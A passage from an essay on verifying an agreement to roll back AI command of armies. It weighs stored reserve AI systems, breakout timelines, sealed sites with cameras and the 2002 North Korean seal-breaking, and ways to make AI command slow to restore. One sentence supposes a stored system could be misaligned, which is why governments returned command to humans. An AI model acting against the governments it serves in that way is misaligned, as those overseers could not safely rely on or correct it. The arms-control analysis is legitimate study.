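If each side kept a stored AI system that it could switch back on in two days, the victim would be ready on day 16 and the cheater would win on day 32. Both sides of the formula change equally, so the margin would still be 16 days. But the reserve would help against a surprise attack. If nobody noticed the breakout until the attack began on day 27, the victim could restore its system by day 29, before the five days of fighting were over. A reserve that can be restored before the enemy can win would make the agreement safe even if inspection failed completely.

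This protection works only if the reserve survives. An attacker would know the victim was relying on it and would try to destroy the stored system, or the data center that ran it, in the first hour. The units would also have to keep training with the system so that they could take its orders at once, and rivals would find that training hard to distinguish from cheating.

A reserve that is ready in two days would also undo most of the rollback. In a crisis, each government would know that the other could restore AI command over a weekend, and each would want to do so first, just as European armies wanted to mobilize first in 1914. Cheating would be harder to detect, because a government with little to restore would leave fewer signs for inspectors to find. The stored system might also be misaligned, and a government that had returned command to humans for that reason could not safely switch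 it on again in an emergency.

The rivals could put the stored systems under seal at declared sites, with cameras that both could watch. International inspectors already guard nuclear material this way, and the seals give warning. When North Korea broke the seals at its Yongbyon reactor complex in December 2002, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors, the world knew within days. North Korea still went on to separate plutonium and test a bomb in 2006, because no government was willing to do what was needed to stop it. Seals on software would give a weaker warning, since they would show only what happened to the sealed copy.

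Strong defenses and trained human staffs, which are a safer reserve than a stored system, would also lengthen E, the time a cheater needs to win. For the victim that needs 60 days to restore its AI command, E would rise from 30 days to 60 if its officers, minefields and coastal guns could hold out for 35 days of open fighting instead of 5. The victim would be ready on day 74, and the cheater would not win until day 80.

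The rivals could also make AI command slower to restore. If both armies rebuilt their brigades around human staffs, retrained their officers to expect orders at a human pace and dismantled the special communications that AI command had used, a cheater with a hidden copy of the software would still need months to reorganize its units. The reorganization would be visible in garrisons and training areas. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that make a feared action difficult or impossible for a state. Rebuilding an army around human staffs would not go that far, but the main obstacle to cheating would become reorganizing the army, which satellites and attachés can observe, instead of obtaining the software, which nobody can count.
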